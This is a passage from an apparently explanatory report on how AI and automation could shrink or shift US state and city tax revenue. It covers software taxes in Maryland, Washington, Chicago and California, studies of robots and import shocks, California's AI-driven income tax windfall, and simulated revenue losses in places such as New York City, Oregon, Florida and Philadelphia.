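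Automation makes origin sourcing harder to defend. Warehouse cities argue that they deserve the sales tax because they put up with the trucks and provide the roads, and their residents have also had jobs in the warehouses. If robots replaced most of Dinuba's warehouse workers, the city's share of the tax would stay the same while its residents earned less. The cities where the customers live would still get nothing, and they may have lost shop jobs too.

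### Empty shops, automated warehouses and delivery fees

When a shop closes, property tax revenue also falls, though usually after a delay. Closures can affect the tax on open shops too. Large chains have argued that assessors should value their working stores as if they were vacant, because similar buildings are vacant when they come up for sale. A Michigan tax tribunal accepted a version of this argument and cut the valuation of a Menards home improvement store in Escanaba from about $8 million to about $3.5 million, but a state appeals court threw out the decision in 2016. At a 1% property tax rate, the cut would have cost local governments about $45,000 a year, as much as losing a 1% sales tax on $4.5 million of shopping.

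AI could cause the same problem in office districts, where a building's value depends on employers needing office space. The losses would be much larger because a downtown office tower can be worth many times as much as a big store.

An automated warehouse can increase property tax revenue, because some states, including California and Texas, tax business equipment as well as buildings. Suppose a retailer installs $50 million of robots and cuts 500 jobs that paid $40,000 each. At a 1% tax rate, the robots bring in $500,000 in the first year. A city with a 2.5% income tax, like Columbus, would lose the same amount on the $20 million of lost pay. But the robots lose value every year, and by the time they are worth half as much, they bring in only $250,000 a year. School districts often get the largest share of property tax, so the city would still lose revenue overall. A state with a 5% income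 tax would lose $1 million a year. In Illinois, New York and Pennsylvania, which don't tax business equipment as property, the robots would bring in no property tax.

Delivery fees are a newer way to raise money from online shopping. Colorado has charged one since July 2022 on orders that include taxable goods and arrive by motor vehicle. It started at 27 cents and raised about $75 million in its first year, which implies around 280 million deliveries. Minnesota has charged 50 cents on orders of $100 or more since July 2024. Both states spend the money on transportation.

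Colorado's 27-cent delivery fee brings in much more per delivery than the state's income tax on the driver. If a driver earns $200 for making 150 deliveries in a day, the income tax of about 4.4% comes to at most 6 cents a delivery. The state would therefore keep most of its revenue from the delivery if the van drove itself, though the fee, like San Francisco's ride tax, wouldn't replace the lost income tax. The state could also lose the fee if drones made the deliveries, unless the law treats them as motor vehicles.

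### An accountant's fee and a subscription

Online shopping mostly changes who sells a taxable product, but replacing office services with software can turn an untaxed purchase into a taxed one. Most states exempt professional services such as accounting and legal advice, though a few, including New Mexico and South Dakota, tax them. More than 20 states tax software subscriptions in some form, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

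Suppose a household pays a local accountant $1,000 a year, of which $800 is the accountant's income after costs. The household then switches to AI tax software that costs $300 and spends the remaining $700 on other things. The accountant doesn't replace the lost client. As in the earlier example of $1 million in wages, the state taxes income at 5% and both taxable sales and company profit at 6%, and 35% of what people buy is taxable. The state can tax the software company's $60 profit on the subscription because the customer lives there.

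| | Accountant | Subscription, software taxed | Subscription, software exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax on the accountant | $40.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Sales tax on the accountant's spending | $16.80 | $0 | $0 |
| Sales tax on the subscription | $0 | $18.00 | $0 |
| Sales tax on what the household saves | $0 | $14.32 | $14.70 |
| Tax on the software company's profit | $0 | $3.60 | $3.60 |
| **Total** | **$56.80** | **$35.92** | **$18.30** |

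In the state that taxes software, the sales tax base grows from $280 of purchases to about $539, so revenue nearly doubles, from $16.80 to $32.32, even though the accountant has lost $800 of income. Where software is exempt, the base shrinks to $245. Agrawal and Fox's view that AI moves tax bases toward consumption fits only a state whose sales tax covers what people switch to.

The state still loses money overall because the income tax was worth more than the sales tax. Its revenue falls 37% if it taxes software and 68% if it doesn't. A state with no income tax would collect more than before if it taxed the subscription, since it had only the $16.80 to lose.

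The gain from taxing software also depends on the subscription price. If competition cut that price to $30, a state that taxes software would collect $22.49 in total, only $1.76 more than a state that exempts it.

As in the earlier example, the state loses more if it already taxes the old service. At 6%, the switch from $1,000 to $300 would have cut the tax on the purchase from $60 to $18. A state that taxes more services therefore collects more now but loses more when AI makes those services cheaper.

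The main objection to taxing software is that many of the buyers will be businesses. In Bhatt's *Marketplace Facilitator Laws*, the Tax Foundation argues that sales taxes should exempt purchases between businesses, because otherwise the tax builds up. A bakery that paid tax on its accounting software would pass the cost on in the price of its cakes, and customers would then pay sales tax on the higher price. The tax also favors large companies that can build their own software over small ones that have to buy it.

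### What states and cities have begun to tax

Four governments have recently extended their taxes on software and related services. The revenue figures are official forecasts from when each government adopted or proposed its change.

| Place | Rate | In effect from | Expected yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 3% | July 2025 | Nearly $500 million a year |
| Washington State | 6.5%, plus local tax | October 2025 | About $1.1 billion over two years |
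| Chicago | 15%, up from 11% | January 2026 | About $1.1 billion a year, at a proposed rate of 14% |
| California | 7.25% or more | January 2027 | About $2 billion a year |

Maryland's tax on data and information technology services, which is separate from its tax on digital advertising revenue, covers programming and system design by people as well as business software subscriptions. The same rate applies to a consultant and to the software that might replace one, so the state collects less when a client switches to cheaper software. If a $300 subscription replaces a $1,000 consulting bill, the tax falls from $30 to $9.

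Washington State has no tax on wages, so it relies heavily on sales tax. Since 2009 it has taxed automated services that customers get online, but it used to exempt those that depended mainly on human effort. The same report could be taxed or exempt, depending on whether a program or a person did most of the work. The 2025 law removed that exemption and also began taxing custom software, technical support, temporary staffing and advertising services. The forecast covers all of these, so only part of the forecast revenue comes from software.

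California is the largest state to make the change. Until now it has generally taxed packaged software only when sold on a disk or other physical medium. The new law, Senate Bill 122, extends the tax to downloads and programs used online. BDO's *California Moves to Subject Digital Prewritten Software to Sales and Use Tax* (2026) reports that the change is expected to raise $900 million for the state's general fund and $1.1 billion for local governments.

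The local 1% share of the software tax will go to different cities than the local tax on goods does. It will generally go to the city of the buyer's address on file with the software company, and cities may not rebate any of it to sellers, according to Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 122 Expands California Sales and Use Tax to Software* (2026). These rules prevent another deal like Dinuba's. But the address on file is often a billing address, so if a company has its headquarters in San Jose and most of its staff in Fresno, all the local tax on its software could go to San Jose. Cities will also have to pay the tax on their own software, which will offset some of their gain.

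AI may help businesses avoid California's new software tax under SB 122 through two of the law's exemptions. Custom software made for a single customer stays untaxed, and AI coding tools are making it much cheaper to produce. A firm that now pays for a standard scheduling program might commission its own version tax-free. The law also exempts a category of cloud service it calls digital infrastructure, according to KPMG's *California governor signs bill to expand taxation of prewritten software* (2026). A business that rents cloud computing and runs a freely available AI model on it might therefore owe less than one that subscribes to a finished AI product. The Sales Tax Institute's *California Expands Sales Tax to Software and SaaS Under SB 122* (2026) reported that the state's tax agency proposed emergency rules on September 1, 2026, to settle how the tax will work.

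That kind of avoidance is harder in Chicago. The city's tax on leases of personal property covers cloud computing as well as subscriptions, because the city treats the remote use of a computer as a rental. Anrok's *Chicago cloud tax jumps to 15% in 2026* (2025) describes the increases from 9% at the end of 2024 to 15% in 2026. The first increase helped replace a $300 million property tax increase that the mayor had proposed, according to Crowe's *Chicago Enacts Significant Tax Increases*.

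For 2026 the mayor proposed raising the rate from 11% to 14%. According to *Using Microsoft, Salesforce, ChatGPT will cost more under Johnson’s Cloud Tax*, from the Illinois Policy Institute, which opposes the tax, this would have brought in $1.1 billion in total, including $333 million from the increase. That total implies about $7.9 billion of taxable leases and subscriptions, some of them for ordinary rented equipment. Three more percentage points on that amount would bring in only $236 million, so the city was probably also counting on customers to spend more. The council set the rate at 15% instead.

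Businesses that use software partly outside Chicago can apportion the tax, and the City of Chicago's *Personal Property Lease Transaction Tax (7550)* lists a form for doing so. Apportioning is fairly simple when a company can count the employees who log in from the city. If the company replaces those employees with AI agents that run on a server somewhere else, it may be able to argue that much of the use has left Chicago.

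## Has automation already reduced state or local revenue?

Industrial robots have already reduced public revenue in the parts of the United States most exposed to them. No study has yet measured a similar loss from AI. Economists needed years of data to detect the effect of robots, and software that can do much of an office worker's job is far newer. Large tax cuts and a stock market boom also affect state budgets for 2025 and 2026, and either could hide a modest fall in revenue from taxes on pay.

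### Robots and imports since 1990

Economists studied the effects of factory robots by comparing American commuting zones, groups of counties where people live and work, from 1990 onward. They estimated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries and how quickly those industries adopted robots. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The most exposed zones had followed the same path as the others before 1990, so an older decline is unlikely to explain the difference.

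Both job losses and lower pay reduce revenue from a wage tax. If 60% of a zone's people have jobs, the zone loses about 0.33% of those jobs and pay in the remaining jobs falls by 0.42%, so total pay falls by roughly 0.75%. A city there with a wage tax would lose about the same share of that tax's revenue. The change was also slow, as the United States took from 1993 to 2007 to add about one robot per thousand workers.

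Spreen, Wang and Yang (2025) found in *Industrial automation and local public goods* that state and local governments more exposed to automation had significant declines in revenue and spending per resident. Most of the spending cuts were to schools, mainly because states gave them less support, and students' test scores also fell.

The researchers compared more exposed governments with less exposed ones, so their results don't show whether total revenue nationwide fell. Some of the money the more exposed governments lost may have gone to other states, where the robots' makers and the factories' shareholders are.

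Import competition from China is a useful parallel for rapid job losses. Feler and Senses (2017), in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, studied American areas where imports reduced the demand for labor and people's incomes. House prices and business activity fell relative to other areas, so local governments collected less property and sales tax and had less to spend on services. State and federal governments could do little to offset the losses, and services suffered more when the rest of the state was also struggling. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022), in *A Replication of “Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods”*, found that the results generally held with a differently constructed sample and without the original weights.

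Like automation, cheaper imports lowered prices for shoppers nationwide, while the lost pay was concentrated in particular places. The research also confirms that property tax protects a town's revenue only for a while.

The parallel is weaker for big cities. Imports hit many factory towns that had few other large employers, whereas office work is concentrated in cities with more varied economies. A closer match would be a small city that depends on a few call centers or insurance back offices.

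### Whole countries may recover when towns don't

*Automation and Taxation* (Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, 2021) compares national tax revenue in 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016 with the number of industrial robots per hour worked and the stock of information and communication technology (ICT), such as computers and software. It accounts for economic growth, public debt and lasting differences between countries.

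Before 2008, countries tended to collect less tax as they added robots. The drop was clearest in taxes on capital (profits and property), while the fall in taxes on labor was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Adding robots was also associated with lower incomes for workers and owners and with lower prices, as one would expect if competition passed much of the savings from automation on to customers.

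Information and communication technology (ICT) is probably a better guide to AI than robots are, because it does mental work. Before 2008, more ICT was associated with fewer jobs but higher wages, and total labor income rose. ICT had no clear effect on total tax revenue in that period, and neither ICT nor robots had one after 2008. Over the full 22 years, however, countries with more ICT collected less tax, mainly because they collected less from capital.

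The researchers conclude that worries about public revenue may be shortsighted if they are based only on a technology's early years. Their evidence for a recovery is thin. They have only 171 observations from 2008 onward, and the estimated effect of robots on total revenue in those years is still negative, at about a third of its earlier size. The financial crisis was also changing tax systems during that period.

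Even a full national recovery would do little for a town that lost its main employer if the new jobs appeared elsewhere. The European data also include social security contributions, which states and cities seldom collect.

### What lenders have noticed

Investors who buy a city's bonds have reason to notice early if its tax base is shrinking, because they may not be repaid. When they see more risk, they demand a higher yield, or annual return. *Industrial Concentration, Property Values, and Municipal Bond Spreads* covers 1,177 American cities from 2005 to 2022. Cities that relied on a few industries paid more to borrow, especially when their property values were also low. If AI hurt such a city's main industry, the city's borrowing costs could rise just as its revenue fell.

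So far, AI hiring in US counties has gone along with higher local revenue and cheaper borrowing. In *The Local Effects of Artificial Intelligence Investments*, Andreadis, Kalotychou and colleagues (2024) counted the job advertisements in each county that listed AI skills. Counties in the top third for AI hiring collected more revenue than similar counties over the next one to three years. The increase came from property tax, not sales tax. When a county's AI hiring rose by one standard deviation, its governments also paid about 0.22 percentage points less on new bonds, which would save about $22,000 a year on a $10 million issue.

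Because AI companies might hire in places that are already doing well, the researchers tried to rule out this explanation by predicting each county's AI hiring from its earlier mix of occupations and comparing neighboring counties. They also found that yields fell after the release of ChatGPT, and more so in counties where there had been more AI hiring.

But the measure picks out places that hire people with AI skills, such as parts of California and Massachusetts. It would miss a county where an insurer bought an AI system from an out-of-state company and laid off its claims clerks. The research is good evidence that AI can raise the tax base where specialists build it, but it provides little evidence about places that only lose jobs to it.

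*Artificial intelligence and local debt* (Dougherty and Makridis, 2026) made the same comparison in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Spain and Sweden, with inconclusive results. Before adjusting for differences between countries and years, governments paid 1.64 percentage points more to borrow for each extra percentage point of AI jobs in their area. Interest rates and AI hiring both rose in the early 2020s, which probably explains much of that link. After the adjustment, the figure fell to 0.13 points and was no longer statistically significant.

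Adding data on unemployment and growth made the link stronger again. When each region was compared only with itself over time, more AI jobs went along with cheaper borrowing, but this result wasn't significant either. The study has 152 observations, too few to settle the question. Local economies may also matter less to lenders in these countries, because many local governments borrow jointly or receive national transfers that offset a weak tax base.

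### California's windfall

The clearest effect of AI on a state budget so far has been to increase revenue. California's personal income tax raised $131.3 billion in the 2024–25 fiscal year and an estimated $152.4 billion in 2025–26, a 16% increase, according to *Initial Comments on the Governor’s May Revision* (2026) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on the budget. Much of the increase came from rising share prices and the AI boom.

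The top 1% of earners usually pay well over a third of California's income tax. The state taxes gains on shares at the same rates as wages, with a top rate above 13%. Many technology workers also receive part of their pay in shares, which count as wages at their market price on the day the worker gets them. An engineer who receives 1,000 shares at $400 each has $400,000 of taxable pay. If the price were $200, the engineer would have $200,000 of taxable pay for the same job, and at a 10% tax rate the state would collect $20,000 less.

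A fall in ordinary office jobs would barely change California's total income tax revenue. A single person earning $60,000 pays the state roughly $1,700 a year in income tax. If 500,000 such workers lost their jobs and found no others, the state would lose about $850 million, or 4% of the $21 billion increase in 2025–26. Rising income tax revenue is therefore poor evidence that automation isn't reducing the state's revenue.

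California's windfall may also include some of the tax revenue that other states are losing. Investors value AI companies partly for the wages their customers expect to save. When an Ohio firm replaces its clerks with an AI subscription, some of the savings can become gains for shareholders in San Francisco, and California taxes those gains.

Even with this money, California expects to spend more than it collects. The state constitution directs much of any extra revenue to schools and debt. CalChamber's *Legislative Analyst Details State’s Fiscal Outlook, Budget Problem* (2025), an account of a briefing to the state's chamber of commerce, reports that much of an unexpected $11 billion in income tax went to those uses in late 2025, while spending was running about $6 billion higher. The Legislative Analyst's Office was then projecting deficits of $35 billion a year from 2027–28 because spending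 was growing faster than revenue.

The outlook has since improved, but EconoTimes' *California’s Revenue Boom Fails to Resolve Long-Term Budget Imbalance* (2026) reported that the office still expects the state to be $2 billion short by the end of 2027–28 and to run deficits above $15 billion a year from 2028–29.

Those figures depend on the stock market. California's Legislative Analyst's Office warned in *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025) that it wasn't safe to bet on the AI boom lasting, even though income tax was growing at double-digit rates. It opened the next year's forecast, *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), with the risk of a market fall. Yu (2026) reported in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* that the deficit facing the next governor, Xavier Becerra, could reach $35 billion a year by 2028–29 if the boom ended abruptly in 2027.

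In May 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described worse possibilities. A repeat of the fairly mild market decline of 2022 could quickly push the budget into deep deficit. A repeat of the dot-com crash, when technology shares collapsed in the early 2000s, could cause a revenue shortfall of $100 billion, about two-thirds of a year's income tax. The office's main forecast already had income tax falling to $141.1 billion in 2027–28 and not passing its 2025–26 level until 2029–30.

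In November, a slide in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares renewed these worries, according to LAist's *California budget analyst warns stock market crash poses risk of ballooning deficit* (2026). If California's income tax revenue falls in 2027, the cause could easily be investors losing faith in AI, in which case the drop would not indicate how many workers AI had replaced.

### The other states

Most other states have had no comparable windfall. Total state tax revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.2% below its 15-year trend after inflation, according to Pew Charitable Trusts, and 39 states were below their own trends. In 2022 the total had been 15% above trend. Revenue picked up in the first 11 months of the 2026 fiscal year, rising 2.9% after inflation from a year earlier. California's growth pulled up that figure, and the median state gained only 0.9%.

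| State tax | Shortfall against 15-year trend, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 4.8% |
| Corporate income tax | 2.9% |
| General sales tax | 2.5% |

Personal income tax had the largest shortfall, as one would expect if automation were shifting income away from wages. But some of those lost wages should have become profit and raised corporate tax revenue, which was also below trend. That doesn't rule out automation, since a company can report little profit while it writes off equipment and research, or earn its profit in another state.

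Tax cuts explain much more of the recent weakness in state revenue than automation does. The states furthest below their revenue trend were Iowa (16.5% below), New Hampshire and Louisiana, and all three had recently made significant tax cuts. States passed the largest net tax cuts on record, in dollars, in fiscal 2023 and 2024. Recent revenue also looks weak because the trend line includes the surge after the pandemic.

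Oregon relies more on personal income tax than any other state, so it should be among the first to show a loss if AI were already cutting deeply into taxes on pay. Its total revenue was 7.2% above trend. This is only one state, and its tax rules and industries affect the figure, but it makes a large hidden loss less likely.

### Missing jobs

The job market gives more reason for concern. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. They attribute the gap to reduced hiring and name AI as a possible cause. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in October that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak.

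Neither figure proves that AI has reduced tax revenue. Companies hired office staff unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, and some of the slowdown since then is probably a correction. Higher interest rates also discouraged hiring. A comparison with an earlier trend can't separate these causes from AI.

Even if AI caused the whole white-collar gap of 1.5 million jobs, the revenue loss would be hard to see. If each job would have paid $80,000, and states would have taxed that pay at an average of 4%, states would be missing $4.8 billion a year, or $1.2 billion a quarter. Their personal income taxes were $7.3 billion a quarter below trend at the end of 2025, so the missing jobs would account for about a sixth of the shortfall. The true share would be smaller, because many of the people who didn't get those jobs found other work and paid tax on it.

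The call center figure is even harder to connect to a state budget because it covers the whole world. A call center job that disappears in Manila doesn't reduce any American city's tax revenue. If a job moves from Ohio to Manila, the Ohio city loses the income tax on that job, even if AI had nothing to do with the move.

Evidence on hiring also conflicts. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) tested whether advertisements for jobs exposed to AI had fallen more than others since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. It found that hiring had slowed overall, with little sign that AI was responsible. Advertisements are an imperfect measure, since a company may post a job and never fill it, or need fewer people for each job it posts.

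### What Maryland can measure

Maryland's Comptroller, the state's chief tax collector, has begun tracking AI's economic effects with the *Maryland AI Economic Impact Tracker* (2026), an online dashboard that the office plans to update every quarter. The October 2026 edition has data on new AI jobs, projected job losses, and businesses' use of AI.

The figures on new jobs are the most reliable. Employers advertised 3,600 AI jobs in Maryland in the first nine months of 2026, 79% more than in all of 2025. AI jobs made up 1.5% of the state's job advertisements in the third quarter, up from 0.6% a year earlier. The count includes only jobs that need technical AI skills, such as training models, and not jobs that involve using a chatbot or building data centers.

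AI jobs made up 3.1% of job advertisements in Howard County, between Baltimore and Washington, while some counties in western Maryland and on the Eastern Shore had few or none. This affects county budgets because Maryland's counties levy their own income taxes on residents. A rural county could lose clerical jobs to AI and gain no AI jobs, even if the state as a whole gained more than it lost.

The tracker has much less information on jobs that AI has already eliminated. It cites a national count of layoff announcements, in which employers gave AI as the reason for 120,136 job cuts between January and September 2026. AI was the most common reason given, accounting for 21% of all announced cuts. But employers can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count misses companies that simply stop hiring. For Maryland, the tracker relies on projections from researchers at Tufts University,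 who estimate how vulnerable each occupation is and calculate the jobs and wages that each area might lose.

None of the dashboard's six sections covers tax revenue, though the Comptroller intends to monitor it. Starting in 2027, the office plans to publish research on how AI could affect the state's revenue and budget, using economic models and a range of scenarios.

The Maryland comptroller's office could test for actual losses because it collects the state's income tax, including the tax that employers withhold from workers' pay. Comparing withholding between industries that use a lot of AI and other industries, county by county, would be a more direct test than counting job advertisements. The office would still have to separate the effects of AI from other causes, such as cuts to federal jobs around Washington.

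## How large could the losses become?

Nobody has yet measured a loss from AI, so estimates of future losses come from simulations, nearly all of which model national governments. The results range from a 15% fall in revenue to a gain, mainly because economists disagree about whether people who lose work will find other work and how much faster the economy will grow.

### What the national simulations assume

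In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report for the research organization RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) simulated US federal revenue if AI displaced 10% of the workforce and, as a hypothetical extreme, all of it. They considered whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether AI suppliers charge a monopoly price or only what the systems cost to run.

The price of AI determines where the lost wages go. If a few suppliers can charge what they like, most of those wages become business profit, which the federal government taxes at 21%. Price and Suresh calculate that Congress would have to roughly double that rate to match the tax on labor. If AI is cheap and widely available, new competitors undercut existing firms and leave them little profit to tax. Prices then fall, and tax revenue can fall too, even if the economy produces as much as before.

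Price and Suresh also found that even if displaced workers eventually find jobs at similar pay, the shock to federal revenue would be equivalent to that of a recession.

A later brief, RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026), suggests that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals most affected. It estimates that taxes on labor make up about two-thirds of federal revenue. This is a better guide than the August report's 84%, which counts all individual income tax, including tax on dividends and share gains.

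In a study for the Windfall Trust, Ieong and colleagues simulated six scenarios for an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Over ten years, tax revenue is roughly flat under the most favorable assumptions and falls by up to 15% under the least favorable. Adding the cost of supporting displaced workers brings the worst result to 28%, so the support costs nearly as much as the lost revenue. They present these results as illustrations, not predictions.

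Neither simulation models a state or a city, and the percentages don't apply to state or local revenue. Much of the federal loss would be in payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare, which states don't collect. A state that relies on sales tax should therefore lose a smaller share of its revenue. But the federal government can tax an American AI company's profit wherever in the country it arises, while a state can tax only the part that the state's rules assign to it.

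Some economists expect AI to improve national finances. Iselin and Nunn project in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030. The gain would be larger if more of the new income went to workers. The top federal rate is 37% on wages but 23.8% on long-term gains on shares, and retirement accounts and charitable endowments shelter many shares from tax, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

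Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner modeled four federal scenarios. In the most severe, job losses are permanent and almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Even then, Elmendorf told an interviewer in Columbia Gorge News, federal debt would reach only about 126% of GDP by 2056, compared with 175% in the official projection.

The improvement comes mostly from spending, so it may not contradict RAND. *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, published in World Commerce Review, explains that Social Security raises retirees' benefits in line with prices, not wages, so a larger economy makes those benefits easier to afford. States and cities would get much less of that help because they spend heavily on the pay of teachers, police officers and nurses. In the Scottish Fiscal Commission's model, faster productivity growth widened the budget gap for the same reason.

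### New York City's five scenarios

One projection, the New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026), does cover a city. The office took four national scenarios from the forecasting company Moody's Analytics, added a harsher fifth, and ran each through its own models of the city's jobs, pay and taxes. The projection covers taxes on personal income, business income, sales and property transactions, which together raise about $43.6 billion, roughly half the city's tax revenue. It excludes the annual property tax.

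The office also gave each scenario a probability. The table compares revenue with the baseline, in which AI raises productivity gradually and disrupts little.

| Scenario | Probability | Total revenue, fiscal 2026–2030 | Revenue in fiscal 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual gains (baseline) | 35% | $229.1 billion | $49.2 billion |
| The AI investment boom collapses | 25% | 3.9% lower | 1.2% lower |
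| AI replaces many jobs quickly | 20% | 2.4% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Growth and pay speed up | 15% | 3.6% higher | 4.9% higher |
| Heavy white-collar job losses | 5% | 6.3% lower | 9.1% lower |

A collapse of the AI boom reduces the city's revenue more over the five years than rapid job replacement does, but revenue almost recovers by 2030. When AI replaces jobs quickly, revenue is close to the baseline in 2027, but the gap is still growing in 2030. A reserve fund is better suited to a collapse than to rapid job replacement.

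In the quick-replacement scenario, pay ends up about 2.5% below the baseline. Personal income tax revenue falls the most, while business tax revenue holds up because firms have higher profit margins. New York can tax some of that profit because it has Wall Street. A city with only back offices would lose jobs and have none of those profits to tax.

If white-collar job losses are heavy, pay is about 7% below the baseline in 2030. The modeled taxes fall further than pay, partly because Wall Street's profits shrink for three years in a row. The five-year shortfall of about $14 billion is roughly twice the $7.2 billion the city expects to hold in its two main reserves.

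Weighting the scenarios by their probabilities gives an expected loss of about $2.8 billion over the five years, or 1.2% of the modeled revenue. That average depends on the office's judgment and doesn't show the range of losses that a budget office has to prepare for. Even the worst scenario is mild by RAND's standards, because labor's share of national income falls by only 1.5 percentage points in it.

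### The same 5% fall in three places

A simpler calculation shows how much the mix of taxes matters. Suppose taxable pay is 5% lower than it would otherwise have been, which falls between New York's two job-loss scenarios, and no new jobs or local profits replace the lost pay. The percentage of total revenue lost is then the exposed tax's share of revenue multiplied by the percentage fall in its base.

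Oregon relies mostly on personal income tax. Wages are about two-thirds of the income that Americans report on their tax returns, so a 5% fall in pay reduces the income tax base by about 3.3% and Oregon's tax revenue by 2.1%.

Florida relies mostly on general sales taxes. Personal income includes pensions, benefits and investment returns as well as wages. Wages are about half of the total, so the same fall in pay reduces household income by about 2.5%. If households eventually cut their taxable purchases in proportion, Florida loses 1.6% of its tax revenue. If they use savings to make up for half of the lost income in the first year, it loses 0.8% that year.

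Philadelphia expects $2.98 billion in fiscal 2027 from its taxes on earnings and net profits. If 98% of that comes from pay, the city would lose $146 million from a 5% drop in taxed pay.

| Place | Exposed tax | Share of revenue | Fall in the base | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Personal income tax | 63.7% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Florida | General sales taxes | 62.9% | 1.3% at first, then 2.5% | 0.8% at first, then 1.6% |
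| Philadelphia | Taxes on earnings and net profits | 45% of the general fund | 4.9% | 2.2% |

By the same method, the average state would eventually lose 1.9%, counting both income and sales taxes. The three places differ less than one might expect because people spend what they earn, so lower earnings also reduce sales tax revenue. Florida's main advantage is that its loss would come later. The loss is probably also a little smaller than the table shows, because many of Florida's residents are retired and tourists pay part of its sales tax.

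The estimate for Oregon is more likely to be too low. It applies the average tax rate to each lost dollar of pay, but Oregon's rates rise with income and RAND expects highly paid jobs to go first. If Oregon taxes wages at 6.5% on average and the lost pay would have been taxed at 8.75%, the loss rises to 2.9%. Philadelphia taxes all pay at flat rates, so its loss depends less on which workers lose pay.

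A 5% fall in wage tax revenue would take a larger shock in Philadelphia than in most cities. Education, medicine and government supply about 45% of the city's wage tax, so if pay in those sectors held steady, pay across all other industries would have to fall by about 9%.

If displacement reached RAND's 10%, the displaced workers had average pay, and none of them found other work, all three losses would double. The effects would differ more between places than between tax systems. City Journal cites a Brookings Institution analysis that puts Washington, D.C., San Jose and Seattle among the most exposed metropolitan areas, and other research that includes Tampa Bay because of its back-office work.

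Tampa would lose no income tax revenue because neither the city nor Florida taxes wages. Washington doesn't tax wages either, but Seattle taxes large employers on their highest salaries, so the city would lose revenue soon after those jobs disappeared. California would bear most of the lost revenue from San Jose, and the state's budget also depends on technology share prices. Tax withheld from stock pay at some of the largest technology companies supplied about 10% of the state's income tax withholding in 2025, CalMatters (2026) reported. If those companies' share prices halved, California would lose about as much withholding as if all pay fell 5%, even without layoffs.

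### What displaced workers would cost

Job losses also raise public spending, though a state's general budget doesn't bear all the cost. Unemployment benefits come from a separate fund that employers pay into through payroll taxes. When the fund runs out, the state borrows from the federal government, and employers later repay the loan through higher taxes.

States charge a higher unemployment tax rate to employers whose former staff claim benefits, but this recovers little from an employer that has automated most of its jobs. If a firm replaces 90 of its 100 workers and each of the 90 collects $400 a week for 20 weeks, the benefits cost $720,000. Some states tax only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, the lowest limit federal rules allow. In those states, even at a 10% rate, the firm would pay only $7,000 a year for its 10 remaining workers and would need about a century to pay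 off the bill. Other employers would cover the shortfall.

Unemployment benefits usually last 26 weeks at most, and after that the costs move to other programs. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, is the largest. The federal government pays 90% of the cost for adults who qualify under the expansion that most states have adopted. If covering one of them costs $8,000 a year, the state pays $800.

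Suppose an office worker who earned $60,000 and paid 5% state income tax loses their job. The state loses $3,000 a year in tax and pays $800 a year for Medicaid. If it also spends $5,000 on retraining, the first year costs $8,800, and each later year without work costs $3,800. A new job at $48,000 would end the Medicaid cost and reduce the lost tax to $600 a year. On these figures, the retraining pays for itself in under two years if it gets the worker into such a job, but it saves the state nothing if the worker would have found one anyway.

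The state's Medicaid figure may fall because people who lose a job to automation and can't find another could also lose their coverage. From January 2027, federal law requires most adults in the expansion group to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering. The loss of coverage would leave public hospitals with more patients who can't pay. Florida hasn't adopted the expansion, so many of its displaced workers wouldn't qualify for Medicaid anyway.

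States would have little money to spare for these costs. The Tax Policy Center's *Slowdown Season* reports that Colorado expects to lose more than $1 billion in revenue over two years, partly because of changes to federal deductions. The state also expects its reserves to fall below the 15% target in state law.

### What AI could save governments

Governments can also use AI themselves. Kansas has replaced its labor department's system for handling unemployment claims. About 90% of people seeking help can now get it online, and software transcribes calls and decides routine cases, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work*. New staff need only two weeks of training. An office like that could handle a surge of claims while hiring far fewer people.

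An AI budgeting tool used by Olympia, Washington, identified more than 30 expensive programs with little effect and up to $28 million in possible savings, about 10% of annual general fund revenue, according to the credit rating agency Moody's in *Interconnected digital platforms unlock value for issuers but cybersecurity is crucial* (2026). As a share of revenue, that is more than four times Philadelphia's loss in the 5% example. But Olympia saves the money only if its council cuts the programs, and residents who use them would call that a cut in services.

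Much of the saving that Agrawal and Fox expect depends on schools, which in the United States spend roughly 80% of their operating budgets on pay and benefits. To save 2% of its budget through staffing alone, a school district would have to cut 2.5% of its staff costs, or about one job in 40 at average pay. Some of those cuts could come from payroll, scheduling and other office work. Classroom teaching is harder to cut, partly because parents value small classes, and Florida's constitution limits class sizes.

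A government that cuts its own staff also shrinks its tax base. In the earlier example, the state and city together collected 8.1 cents on each dollar of local pay, so cutting $1 million from their local salaries would save them about $919,000 after the lost tax revenue, before the cost of the software.

Agrawal and Fox add that large governments may benefit most from AI because they have more data. A small city whose main employer is a call center could therefore lose a large share of its tax base while saving little money with AI.

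### The case that the losses will be small

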